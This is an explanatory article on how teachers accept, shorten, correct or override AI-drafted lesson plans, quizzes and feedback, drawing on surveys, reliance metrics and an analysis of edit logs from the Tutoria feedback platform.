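# How teachers correct AI-written teaching materials, and what their edits show about professional judgment

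## What teachers do with an AI-written draft before students see it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a lesson plan, a quiz or a comment on a pupil's homework in a few seconds. Many teachers now start from such text and then decide whether to use, change or discard it. They have information about their class that the model lacks, and they remain responsible for the result. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) point out from interviews in Punjab, Pakistan, that a question paper that doesn't follow the set textbook, or a comment that is wrong about a struggling student, becomes the teacher's error once it reaches the class. So whenever teachers give a task to a model, they also have to check the result.

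Teaching material here means anything written for instruction: lesson plans, explanations, exercises, quizzes and written feedback to students. A draft is the model's output before a teacher decides what to do with it. This definition excludes letters to parents and school paperwork. It also excludes chatbots that talk directly with students, because students see their output before a teacher can.

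### How many teachers use AI for this work

The latest US figure for educators' use of AI comes from a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reported that 59% of K-12 educators (kindergarten to the end of high school) used AI tools in the 2025–26 school year, and that 64% of those users said AI freed up time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. Gallup surveyed 1,952 educators between 28 July and 14 August 2026, according to *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It* (Utecht, 2026). Use was highest among those aged 40 to 49 (67%) and lowest among those aged 60 and over (46%). Gallup counted both chatbots and adaptive learning systems as AI tools, so some of the 59% may never have had a draft to check.

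Teachers' use of AI rose quickly and then levelled off. In the autumn of 2023, 18% of K-12 teachers used AI for teaching, according to RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*. Gallup found that 60% of public-school teachers used it in the 2024–25 school year, as Ash reported in *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*. The EdWeek Research Center found that educators' use held steady over the past year, according to Langreo (2026) in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, put use at 85% of teachers for 2024–25, as reported in GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). Growth cannot explain the gap between this figure and Gallup's, since both cover the same school year. The two organisations probably reached different teachers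 or counted different things as use.

Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 teachers for the US broadcaster NPR in April and May, found that 62% had used AI for their work. Among these users, 69% had used it to create study guides, quizzes or classroom materials (about 43% of all teachers), 52% to write or plan lessons and units (about 32%), and 15% to grade or give written feedback (about 9%). About half of all teachers used AI for planning, preparation or administration on at least one day in an average school week, but only 8% did so on all five.

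British teachers also use AI mostly for preparation. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*, based on data from the UK polling service Teacher Tapp, puts lesson planning at 54%, quizzes at 50% and live lesson delivery at 11%.

### Lesson plans, quizzes and feedback

Normally only the teacher reads a lesson plan, so they can drop a weak activity partway through the lesson without students knowing it was planned. The teacher also presents the plan in their own words, which gives them a second chance to fix it.

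Students read a quiz directly and all at once, so an ambiguous question confuses the whole class. A mistake in the answer key gets right answers marked wrong. But a teacher who knows the subject can test a quiz by working through it.

A feedback message also goes straight to the student, but usually to only one, and perhaps no other adult will ever see it. Farooq and colleagues observe that neither a lesson plan nor a feedback comment has a correct answer to score it against. The quality of feedback depends on the curriculum and on what the teacher knows about the student. A teacher with thirty answers to mark has thirty feedback drafts to read.

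### The path of a draft

Teachers can shape a draft before the model writes it. They may name the year group, the textbook or the marking criteria in the prompt, and some tools take further input. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examines Tutoria, a feedback platform where the teacher first tags a student's short answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The model then drafts a comment based on the question, the answer and the tag, so even a draft the teacher doesn't edit reflects the teacher's judgment of the answer.

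Teachers can next correct a draft inside the tool, once it is on the screen. In Tutoria, the teacher can accept the comment, edit it or write a new one before the student receives it. Many tools can also generate another version, though teachers do not always want one. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes university teaching assistants who rarely pressed the regenerate button. They found the first draft good enough to work from and preferred to make small changes by hand. Other teachers go back and forth with the model. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn't Optional in the Classroom* recounts a study in which seven middle-school mathematics teachers used ChatGPT to fit word problems to their students' interests. They asked it about streamers and snacks and repeatedly corrected the results. A problem about a specific video game worked, but one about video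 games in general did not. Teachers vary a good deal in how much they work with the model this way. In a trial in 24 Turkish schools, described in Edutopia's *Using AI for Lesson Planning*, teachers tended to do just enough with the tool to get a lesson out of it.

After that, the teacher often pastes the draft into a document or a set of slides and continues editing it there, where the platform doesn't record the changes. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rare view of edits made both inside and outside the tool. Over two text-to-speech (TTS) lessons, in which a synthetic voice narrates the slides, an educator gave the system twelve revision instructions in five rounds and then made further changes directly in the files. The researchers had kept the generation sessions, the raw output and the lessons that learners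 finally received, so they could also describe the changes made in the files, which a log of the instructions would not have shown.

Teachers have a last chance to correct the material aloud, while teaching the class. They can skip an exercise, fix a slide while students are looking at it, or replace the model's example with one about the school's own playground. These changes leave no written record unless someone in the room takes notes. Teachers don't get this chance with a comment that a student reads at home.

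In some systems, other teachers work on the AI's draft before the classroom teacher receives it. During the curation phase of Shiksha Copilot, a lesson-planning tool for government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka, 23 teachers with subject expertise worked with the AI to produce accurate base plans. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) reports that 1,043 classroom teachers then received the system and could adapt the plans to their own lessons. A classroom teacher who changes little in such a plan may be working from text that another teacher has already corrected.

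### Five responses to one draft

An invented case shows what a teacher can do once a draft exists. A science teacher asks a class of ten-year-olds why a puddle disappears on a sunny day. One pupil writes: "The sun boils the puddle and the water goes up into the air." The model drafts this comment, 60 words long:

> Well done! You noticed that the water goes into the air. This is evaporation. It happens when water reaches 100 °C and its particles gain enough energy to escape as water vapour. To improve your answer, explain what the particles are doing, and think about what could make the puddle disappear even faster, such as wind or a larger surface.

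The comment is friendly and fluent, but it contains a mistake. Water evaporates at temperatures far below 100 °C, which is why puddles dry up. Worse, the mistake fits the pupil's own false belief that the puddle boiled.

| Response | What the teacher does | What the pupil reads |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Passes the draft on unchanged | All 60 words, including the mistake |
| Shorten | Cuts words and keeps most of the content | "Well done! The water goes into the air. This is evaporation. It happens when water reaches 100 °C. Now explain what the particles are doing." |
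| Reframe | Keeps the topic and changes the tone, purpose, context or type of message | "Think back to the puddle by the school gate. Did you see any bubbles? What does that tell you?" |
| Correct | Repairs an error of fact, language or answer key | The original comment, except that evaporation now "happens at any temperature, when particles at the surface gain enough energy to escape" |
| Override | Replaces the model's judgment with the teacher's own, or discards the draft | "Not quite yet. Boiling and evaporation are different. Which one happened to the puddle, and how do you know?" |

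The number of words a teacher changes is a poor guide to how much the edit helps the student. The shortened comment has lost more than half its words but still misleads the student, while the corrected one changes only the misleading phrase.

The boundaries between the responses are also less sharp than the table suggests. The reframed comment happens to drop the false sentence, so a researcher could classify it as a correction too. It also resembles the override, since both end in a question, but a teacher who overrides the draft has decided that the pupil holds a misconception, whereas the model treated the answer as good but in need of more detail.

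### Review as a safeguard

Schools and the companies that sell them AI tools often answer worries about the output by saying that a teacher reviews it. The current phrase is "teacher in the loop", adapted from "human in the loop", the general term for a system in which a person checks or approves what a machine produces. By mid-2025, about two dozen US states had issued guidelines meant to keep AI a complement to teachers' judgment, according to an Associated Press story that MarketBeat carried. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), on a course that replaced lectures with weekly closed-book tests, reports that AI-generated learning sheets were usable at the scale of the course only with human review built in, and predicts that better models will still need that review.

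A teacher's review has to catch several kinds of problem. A draft can state something false, as the evaporation comment does. It can be biased, and Borchers and colleagues cite evidence that models' feedback varies with superficial cues such as gendered language. It can also be poor teaching, for instance when it gives away the answer before the student has had time to think. A teacher who knows the subject has a fair chance of catching a false statement. Bias is harder to catch, because it may appear only when someone compares many comments, and teachers read them one at a time. Review doesn't always improve a draft, because teachers can hold mistaken beliefs of their own, as the same researchers note. One example is the persistent myth that each pupil has a "learning style" to which lessons should be matched. Where teachers seldom change anything, the model's defaults and the tool's design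 largely determine what students receive.

Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. In Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California, says AI cut the time she spends writing multiple-choice questions from more than an hour to five minutes. But Joann Purcell, who teaches mathematics near Chicago, finds looking for mistakes in AI-written questions so tedious that she might as well write the questions herself. Practice may not make this work easier. Candace Walkington, who led the study of the seven mathematics teachers, told EdSurge that adapting the output took no less effort after three years, even with training.

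Most teachers work out for themselves how much checking is enough. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public-school teachers in February and March 2026. In the survey, 18% of teachers said they had received formal guidance from their administrators on how to use AI, and 58% said they had no formal or informal guidance on using it for grading and feedback.

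### Professional judgment

The safeguard relies on professional judgment, meaning a teacher's reasoned decision about what suits particular students, for which the teacher is accountable. Drawing on older research on assessment, Farooq and colleagues write that whoever judges a piece of work has to know what good work of that kind looks like, see where this piece falls short, and be able to improve it. This depends partly on knowing the subject and the learners.

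Editing the evaporation comment takes knowledge of both science and the pupil. Any science teacher in the building could strike out the 100 °C. Only the pupil's own teacher might know that this child says "boils" for anything that gets warm, and so needs a quick chat about the word instead of a written correction. The same teacher might be the only one who knows that the child has read "Well done!" on the last six pieces of work and stopped believing it. A factual correction may therefore show little more than knowledge of science, while a change of tone that looks trivial may depend on months of knowing one child.

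An unedited draft is even harder to interpret than an edited one, because a platform can record that a teacher accepted it but not whether the teacher agreed with it or trusted it. Researchers can now compare thousands of drafts with what teachers finally sent or taught. It is still unclear how much the edits, and the many places where teachers made none, reveal about the judgment schools rely on.

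## What an unedited draft can and cannot show

A platform's record that a teacher accepted a feedback comment is good evidence of what the student received, but it tells us little about what the teacher thought, because teachers press the same button whether or not they read the comment.

### Acceptance, agreement, trust and reliance

Acceptance describes only what the teacher did with the draft. Agreement is the teacher's judgment, after reading, that the draft is right for these students. Trust is an attitude, the teacher's expectation that the system will do well where it could do harm. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever the teacher thinks of it.

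The distinction between trust and reliance comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. In their account, which borrows from social psychology, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

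People can also rely on advice from a source they distrust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still best. Another customer may trust the adviser but reject one suggestion. Similarly, a teacher with a low opinion of a tool may send its comment on a simple sum because that comment is fine. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision.

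Experiments find only a loose link between how much people say they rely on an AI system and how often they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation was 0.425, so participants' stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. If teachers resemble these participants, a survey question about trust will only roughly predict how often they accept AI-written materials, and a high acceptance rate will be only a rough sign of trust.

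People can also trust one function of a system but not another, which Lee and See call functional specificity. A mathematics teacher may trust a tool to write practice questions but not to comment on a proof. A single acceptance rate for both the questions and the comments would hide this difference.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it enough. Complacency is paying less attention to a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both, which earlier work had mostly treated separately. They found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A teacher who checks thirty comments at lunchtime while setting up an experiment for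 the next class is in this position.

The classic cases come from transport. Lee and See mention the Royal Majesty, a cruise ship whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A system's good performance can make such lapses more likely. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones.

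A teacher may also miss an error because another part of the draft is right. According to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people check its reasoning less carefully. A teacher who agrees that the pupil's answer about the puddle deserves praise might therefore skim the statement that water evaporates at 100 °C.

Even people whose only task is to judge advice accept a lot of bad advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants corrected wrong AI advice in 40.0% of trials when it came without an explanation and in 37.7% when it came with one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A tool that explains its drafts may therefore do little to help teachers catch the bad ones.

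### What can lie behind an unedited draft

Automation bias is only one reason for leaving a draft unchanged. The table lists seven situations that can produce the same entry in a platform's log.

| What happened | Did the teacher agree with the draft? | Did the teacher rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher read it and approved of it | Yes | Yes |
| The teacher read it and thought it tolerable | Only partly | Yes |
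| The teacher did not read it | No, since agreement requires reading | Yes |
| The teacher disliked it but thought a change would take too long | No | Yes |
| The teacher left it alone for the sake of a particular student | Yes, for this student | Yes |
| The teacher changed it later, outside the tool | Not with the version in the log | Partly |
| The teacher needed it only for paperwork | Perhaps never considered it | Not in teaching |

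The table has no column for trust because none of the seven situations shows whether the teacher trusted the tool. A teacher who doesn't read a draft may trust the tool or may have run out of time. Borchers and colleagues similarly warn that acceptance in their Tutoria records may reflect time pressure, intentions towards particular students or the effort of editing.

Some of these situations are more common with one kind of material than another. Drafts generated only as paperwork are mostly lesson plans. A school may require a written plan for every lesson, and a teacher who has taught the topic for years may generate one, file it and teach from memory. Teachers also make later changes mostly to plans and worksheets, which limits what the platform records from Karnataka can show, but the logged version of a feedback comment is usually the final one. Consideration for a particular student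 matters most for feedback. A teacher who normally cuts long comments may leave one intact for a student who rereads every word, and the reason won't appear in the log.

Edits are ambiguous too. A teacher may replace "great" with "good" as a matter of taste, or add a first name to every comment out of habit. If the school requires evidence of review, a teacher may change a word just so that the log contains an edit. Edits can also be mistakes. If the model had correctly written that water evaporates at any temperature, a teacher who half remembered the science might have changed "any temperature" to "100 °C". The change would look like careful review in the log, but the pupil would receive a false statement.

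### The cost of an edit

Several of these situations fit the rule that a teacher edits a draft when the expected gain exceeds the effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes the same trade-off in decision-making generally. People weigh the benefit of thinking harder against the effort it seems to require. They are less likely to accept bad advice when it could lead them to send their boss an unprofessional email than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

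Suppose a teacher has 120 comments to send, each a little too long. Shortening one takes 40 seconds, so shortening all of them would take 80 minutes. The teacher would prefer shorter comments, but not enough to spend 80 minutes on them, and sends them unedited. The log records 120 acceptances, even though the teacher thought every comment was too long.

When teachers are short of time, they rely more on a drafting tool, because the draft is already there and needs only a click. Lee and See's operator relies on the machine less when short of time, because it stays off by default and the operator has no time to switch it on.

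The rule also applies to the decision to read. Reading pays off only if the draft turns out to be faulty, the teacher notices the fault and the repair is worth the effort. In symbols, reading is worthwhile when

p × d × (g − c) > r

where p is the share of drafts that are faulty, d is the chance that the teacher notices a fault, g is the gain from repairing it, c is the effort of the repair and r is the effort of reading. All the efforts and gains are in seconds of the teacher's time.

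Suppose a teacher takes 15 seconds to read a draft comment and 60 to repair it, notices three faults in four, and values a repair at ten minutes of their time. Each repair then brings a net gain of 540 seconds. If one draft in five is faulty, the expected gain from reading a draft is 0.2 × 0.75 × 540, or 81 seconds, which is more than the 15 it takes. If one in fifty is faulty, the expected gain drops to about 8 seconds, and reading is no longer worth the time. The teacher then stops reading, and two or three of the 120 students receive a faulty comment. Better drafts can therefore raise acceptance both because teachers have less to correct and because they have less reason to check.

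Teachers don't actually do this calculation, and many would say they have a duty to check, however much effort it takes. Most of the gain from the teacher's effort also goes to the student. A more serious objection is that the rule can explain any pattern of edits after the fact, since nobody observes the gain directly. But researchers can test the rule's prediction that teachers will edit more if editing takes less effort and nothing else changes.

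An unedited draft is better evidence of a teacher's judgment when changes are easy to make. If a teacher reads a draft and leaves it alone when one tap would shorten it, the length probably didn't bother them much. If shortening it meant copying the text into another program, leaving it alone is only weak evidence that they found the length acceptable.

### Two teachers who accept 85% of their drafts

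Two hypothetical teachers each receive 100 drafts, of which 20 are faulty. Teacher A reads closely and edits 15 drafts, all of them faulty. Teacher B picks 15 drafts at random to edit and repairs any faults in them. Since one draft in five is faulty, B repairs 3 faulty drafts on average.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts edited | 15 | 3 |
| Sound drafts edited | 0 | 12 |
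| Sound drafts accepted | 80 | 68 |
| Faulty drafts accepted | 5 | 17 |
| Acceptance rate | 85% | 85% |

Although the two teachers have identical acceptance rates, Teacher B's students receive more than three times as many faulty drafts as Teacher A's. They are hardly better off than if Teacher B had sent every draft unread, which would have given them all 20 faulty ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues describe this as a difference between the quantity of reliance, which is how often a person goes along with the system, and its quality, which depends on whether the person does so in the right cases. Their framework covers yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a correct recommendation always produces a wrong result. On that assumption, only 71 of B's 100 final decisions would be right (68 correct recommendations followed and 3 wrong ones overridden), compared with 80 if no human were involved.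 But changing a few words in a sound comment on a draft usually leaves it sound, so B's students would receive 83 sound comments.

The example depends on knowing which 20 drafts are faulty, and a vendor with only a log doesn't know this. An acceptance rate of 85% could also come from a teacher who read all 100 drafts, found 15 faulty and corrected them.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers define appropriate reliance as following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Some common measures do not fully capture this. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement fraction as the number of decisions that match the system's divided by all decisions. This is close to an acceptance rate, and would be 85% for both teachers. The switch fraction is the number of times people change their minds to match the system, divided by the number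 of times they initially disagreed with it. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither fraction takes account of whether the advice was correct.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that do. Participants first decide alone, then see the AI's advice, and then decide again. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* the researchers leave out cases where the first decision and the advice were the same, because nobody can tell from such a case which of the two the person relied on. The formulas are:

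RAIR = ΣCAIR / ΣCA

RSR = ΣCSR / ΣIA

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is CAIR divided by CA, where CA is the number of cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct, and CAIR is the number of those in which the person ended up with the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is CSR divided by IA, where IA is the number of cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, and CSR is the number of those in which the person kept to the right answer. Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and someone who relied perfectly would score 1 on both.

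RSR clearly separates the two teachers. Suppose each of them, working alone, would have written a sound comment in all 20 cases where the draft was faulty. Teacher A overrode 15 of those drafts and scores 0.75, while Teacher B overrode 3 and scores 0.15. RAIR measures the opposite skill, learning from the draft. It would count a case where a history teacher misremembered a date, saw the right one in the draft and used it.

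Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish following the AI too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. They then compare three scores: R, the best anyone could expect from combining the human's and the AI's recommendations; Rᵐ, the best possible at the person's actual reliance level; and B, the person's actual score. They scale the differences by Δ, the gap between R and a baseline, which is the score from always following the AI or from never following it, whichever is better.

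Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

A simplified version works for the two teachers. The score is the number of sound comments, and the baseline is the score from accepting every draft. The baseline is 80 and the best possible score is 100, so Δ is 20. With 15 edits, nobody can score above 95. Both teachers therefore have a reliance loss of (100 − 95) / 20, or 0.25, because 15 edits are too few for 20 faults. Teacher A has no discrimination loss because A edited only faulty drafts. Teacher B scored 83, so B's discrimination loss is (95 − 83) / 20, or 0.6. Telling B to edit more would help a little, but most of B's loss comes from editing the wrong drafts.

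These measures are hard to apply to teaching materials. RAIR and RSR require a decision made before the AI gives its advice, but a teacher who wrote a full comment before seeing the draft would save no time. The teacher's tags in Tutoria record part of such a decision, but they also shape the draft, so the draft is not independent of them. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions, people make no separate judgment before seeing the AI's, and that those who do decide first may stick to their first answer.

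All of the measures also assume that someone can say which outputs are wrong. Raees and Papangelis observe that generative AI output often has no fixed right answer, and that researchers have done little to develop measures for it. Anyone would call a wrong date an error, but whether a comment is too long depends on the reader. The scores also may not carry over to teachers, since 20 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited novices, mostly crowd workers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, lay participants used AI advice to choose between the common cold, influenza and dengue. Teachers know their subject better than such participants know theirs, and they have to deal with the consequences of their decisions.

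### Counting acceptance as approval

A company that sells a drafting tool already has the acceptance rate and has good reason to publish it. It could advertise that "Teachers approve 85% of our drafts." That claim would apply equally to Teacher A and Teacher B, and the figure would include drafts that teachers never read and plans made only to be filed.

Mistaking acceptance for quality does more harm inside the company, where staff may use acceptance to compare versions of the tool. They would then keep changes that raise acceptance without improving the drafts. If a redesign hid the edit box behind an extra click, for example, teachers would edit less because editing took more effort, and acceptance would rise. Longer drafts could have the same effect if teachers gave up reading them.

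Acceptance may also become a training signal, meaning data from which a model learns what to produce. Borchers and colleagues suggest that systems which adapt to a teacher's earlier edits might fit classroom practice better, which is reasonable if the edits reflect judgment. A simple version would treat each accepted draft as a good example and each edited draft as a bad one. Teacher A's record would work quite well for this, because all 15 edited drafts are faulty and only 5 of the 85 accepted ones are. Teacher B's record would be useless for finding faults, because 20% of both the accepted and the edited drafts are faulty.

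Pooling data from many teachers doesn't solve the problem if most of them check carelessly. With one Teacher A and nine Teacher Bs, 28% of the edited drafts would be faulty, compared with 19% of the accepted ones. The model would learn far more about the nine teachers' random changes than about faults.

Even careful teachers would teach the model something unintended. Correcting the faults they notice teaches the model to avoid them, but accepting drafts with faults they missed reinforces those faults. After several rounds, the remaining faults would tend to be the ones that teachers find hardest to see. Teachers would also accept more of the model's writing with each round, and by the cost rule they would have less and less reason to read it. A system tuned to one teacher would also pick up that teacher's misconceptions, such as a belief in learning styles.

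### Finding out whether a check took place

Reading time is the easiest measure to add to a log, since the platform only has to record when a draft appeared and when the teacher sent it. An adult needs about 15 seconds to read 60 words, so a teacher who sends a 60-word comment after two seconds can't have read it all. Long times are harder to interpret, because the teacher may have read the comment three times or been interrupted. Teachers may also object to a timer on their work, and those who know about it can wait before clicking.

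Asking teachers why they accepted a draft gives better evidence of whether they agree with it than the absence of edits does. A tool could offer a few options when a teacher accepts a draft, such as "good as it is", "good enough" and "no time to change it". Even at five seconds each, answering for 120 comments would take ten extra minutes, so it makes sense to ask about only a sample. Some teachers will press whichever option comes first, and few will admit in software their employer provides that they didn't read the draft.

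Planted errors directly test how well a teacher checks a draft, and researchers use them in experiments on error detection. Someone inserts known faults into a few drafts and counts how many the teacher repairs, which comes close to measuring RSR without asking the teacher to write a comment first. The method needs expert time to devise believable faults, and a safeguard that stops any missed fault before it reaches a student. It also needs a fair number of faults, because a teacher who catches three out of five might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. How well a teacher catches wrong dates is a poor guide to how well they catch comments with a discouraging tone. Teachers who expect planted errors will probably read more closely than usual, and those who don't may feel deceived when they find out.

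Follow-up interviews can uncover reasons that no log contains, such as that a particular student rereads every word. They work best within a day or two, with the drafts in front of the teacher. Each interview takes half an hour, plus transcription and analysis, so a study can include dozens but not thousands. Teachers may also have forgotten why they left a comment unchanged and give a sensible reason that they came up with afterwards.

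To learn about changes teachers make outside the tool, researchers need copies of the slides, worksheets and comments that students received. Teachers have to agree to share them, and someone has to match each one to its draft. The comparison shows what changed but not why, and it misses anything the teacher said aloud. Recordings or observers would capture what was said, but they would cost much more, and teachers may prepare more carefully for a lesson with a visitor.

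A vendor could also test directly whether teachers accept long comments because shortening them takes effort. It could give a random half of its teachers a button that shortens a comment in one tap. If these teachers shortened many more comments than the others, effort would explain much of the earlier acceptance. The test is cheap, but a prominent button may lead teachers to think the comments are too long. The vendor would also learn nothing about teachers who never read the drafts, since they would have no reason to press the button.

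## Platform records of edits to AI-written feedback

On the Tutoria platform, teachers tag a student's short answer, and a model then drafts a comment on it. Tutoria keeps both the draft and the comment the student receives. Borchers and colleagues compared the two for 1,349 drafts that 117 teachers had reviewed. The teachers sent 1,050 of them (77.8%) unchanged. The other 299 give some idea of what makes teachers intervene, but the records come from several settings, and a large share come from a few very active teachers.

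### The settings behind the Tutoria records

Some of the drafts come from Brazilian high-school classes that answered chemistry questions about the periodic table. Others come from a controlled experiment in which university instructors commented on answers from introductory computer science. In a third group, computer science students answered questions about algorithms and computer architecture outside their regular courses. The published acceptance rate therefore combines teachers who were writing to real classes with teachers who were taking part in a study. An instructor in an experiment has less reason to care whether a comment suits a student they will never meet, but may also want to look diligent.

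Tutoria also changed models, from OpenAI's GPT-4 in early versions to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, in later ones. In the final phase, DeepSeek-V3 ran as several cooperating agents. The researchers did not analyse the models separately because they were studying teachers, not model quality. But what teachers edit depends on what the model writes, so a difference between early and late records could as easily come from the drafts as from the teachers. Both models are also well behind today's best. Teachers might edit a current model's drafts less because they contain fewer mistakes, or more because they are longer.

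Teachers can tag the whole answer or selected parts of it. This probably lowers the edit rate, because the model doesn't have to work out whether the answer is right. On a platform where the model had to decide that itself, teachers would have more judgments to overrule.

### How much the edits changed

Borchers and colleagues measured edits in two ways, by counting words and by comparing meanings. For the second they used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, 384 of them in this case, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares the two lists:

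similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the embedding of the draft and b is the embedding of the final comment. We get a · b by multiplying each number in a by its counterpart in b and adding the results. |a| and |b| are the lengths of a and b when pictured as arrows. If the embeddings had only two numbers each, say (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction would be 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom would be 5 × 5 = 25, giving a similarity of 0.96. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

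The edited comments had an average similarity of 0.88 to their drafts, and their average length fell from 48.4 words to 41.0. The researchers conclude from this that teachers mostly condensed the drafts and seldom corrected them.

The similarity score only weakly supports the second half of that conclusion. If a teacher changed "when water reaches 100 °C" to "at any temperature" in the comment about the puddle, the score would probably stay close to 1 because almost all of the text would be the same. Trimming a polite opening phrase could produce the same score. Small differences in the score are also harder to trust because the developers of the embedding model trained it mainly on English, while many of the teachers were presumably writing in Portuguese.

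The word counts are easier to interpret. Drafts that teachers left alone averaged 41.9 words, about the same length as the comments teachers had edited. The researchers also compared edited and unedited drafts from the same teacher, which rules out the explanation that teachers who edit most happened to receive longer drafts. The difference was 6.4 words, and one that consistent would arise by chance only about once in 40 tries. This comparison can include only teachers with both edited and unedited drafts, at most 60 of the 117.

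Borchers and colleagues describe wordiness itself as a trigger for editing and connect it with trainee English teachers' complaints about the length of AI feedback. But an extra six words take less than two seconds to read. Length may be partly a sign of other things teachers dislike, since longer drafts also tend to contain more explanation, more claims that could be wrong and more advice that the teacher might not want to give.

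### Corrective and high-information feedback

The researchers also sorted the comments into four types. Corrective feedback states whether the answer is right, or gives the right answer, with little explanation. For the puddle, it might be "Not quite: the water evaporated, it didn't boil." High-information feedback adds explanations, strategies or prompts, such as a description of what the particles do and a question about whether the student saw any bubbles. Reinforcement or punishment consists only of a judgment, such as "Great work!" The fourth type was "other".

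They coded each distinct message once, which reduced the 1,349 drafts to 834. One accepted draft was pure reinforcement, and they left it out. The remaining counts give an edit rate for each type:

| Type of draft | Accepted | Edited | Total | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-information | 275 | 106 | 381 | 28% |
| Corrective | 381 | 71 | 452 | 16% |

Teachers were nearly twice as likely to edit a high-information draft as a corrective one. They still accepted 72% of the high-information drafts, which had longer explanations.

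The paper's results list 381 corrective and 275 high-information drafts among those that teachers left unedited, but its discussion section wrongly states that high-information drafts were more common. The results fit the rest of the argument better, since teachers who prefer short corrective comments should leave more of those unedited.

Editing also changed how many messages were of each type. The table covers the 177 distinct messages that teachers revised, and its final counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

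| Type | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| High-information | 106 (59.9%) | 85 (48.0%) |
| Corrective | 71 (40.1%) | 77 (43.5%) |
| Reinforcement or punishment | 0 | 13 (7.3%) |
| Other | 0 | 2 (1.1%) |

The abstract describes this as a shift from high-information explanations towards concise corrective feedback. High-information comments fell by 21, but corrective ones rose by only 6, while 13 comments became bare praise or criticism. Many high-information comments may have become corrective while some corrective ones became bare judgments, but the totals don't show how many comments made each change.

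The evidence for the shift is also fairly weak. The researchers' test gives a probability of 0.033 that chance alone would produce a change this large. But it treats the drafts and the final comments as two separate sets of messages, when they are the same 177 messages before and after editing. A test for paired data would compare the number of comments that changed from high-information to another type with the number that changed the other way.

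Coders could disagree about which type a message belongs to. After a trial round on 83 messages, four coders each took a random share of the rest, so one person chose the category for most messages. For example, they classed as corrective a comment that the student's answer is right because it mentions "devices", which the question's context also mentions, but another coder might have called that an explanation.

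### Overrides and changes of purpose

A researcher on the team also read revisions in which teachers had simplified the drafts. In one, the draft congratulated the student on a correct statement, and the teacher replaced it with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." This is an override in the sense used for the puddle comment, because the teacher rejected the model's assessment of the answer. The disagreement is odd because the model had been given the teacher's own tag for the answer. Perhaps the model overpraised an answer tagged as partially correct, or perhaps the teacher tagged the answer quickly and reconsidered after seeing it praised.

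In another case, the draft correctly told a student that their answer was right and encouraged them. The teacher kept the verdict but replaced the encouragement with a warning about possible plagiarism. The teacher may have recognised the wording from a website or another student's work, neither of which was in the prompt. This edit is a reframing because it changed the purpose of the message.

A third teacher received a detailed comment in English and sent a shorter, corrective one in Brazilian Portuguese. The teacher may only have wanted to change the language, and may have shortened the comment only because they were rewriting it anyway. The edit would still count in the statistics as a move away from high-information feedback, as it would if the teacher had thought the explanation gave too much away. A fourth teacher replaced a longer explanation with simple congratulations to the student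 for identifying something about the CPU, apparently because they disagreed with the draft's teaching approach.

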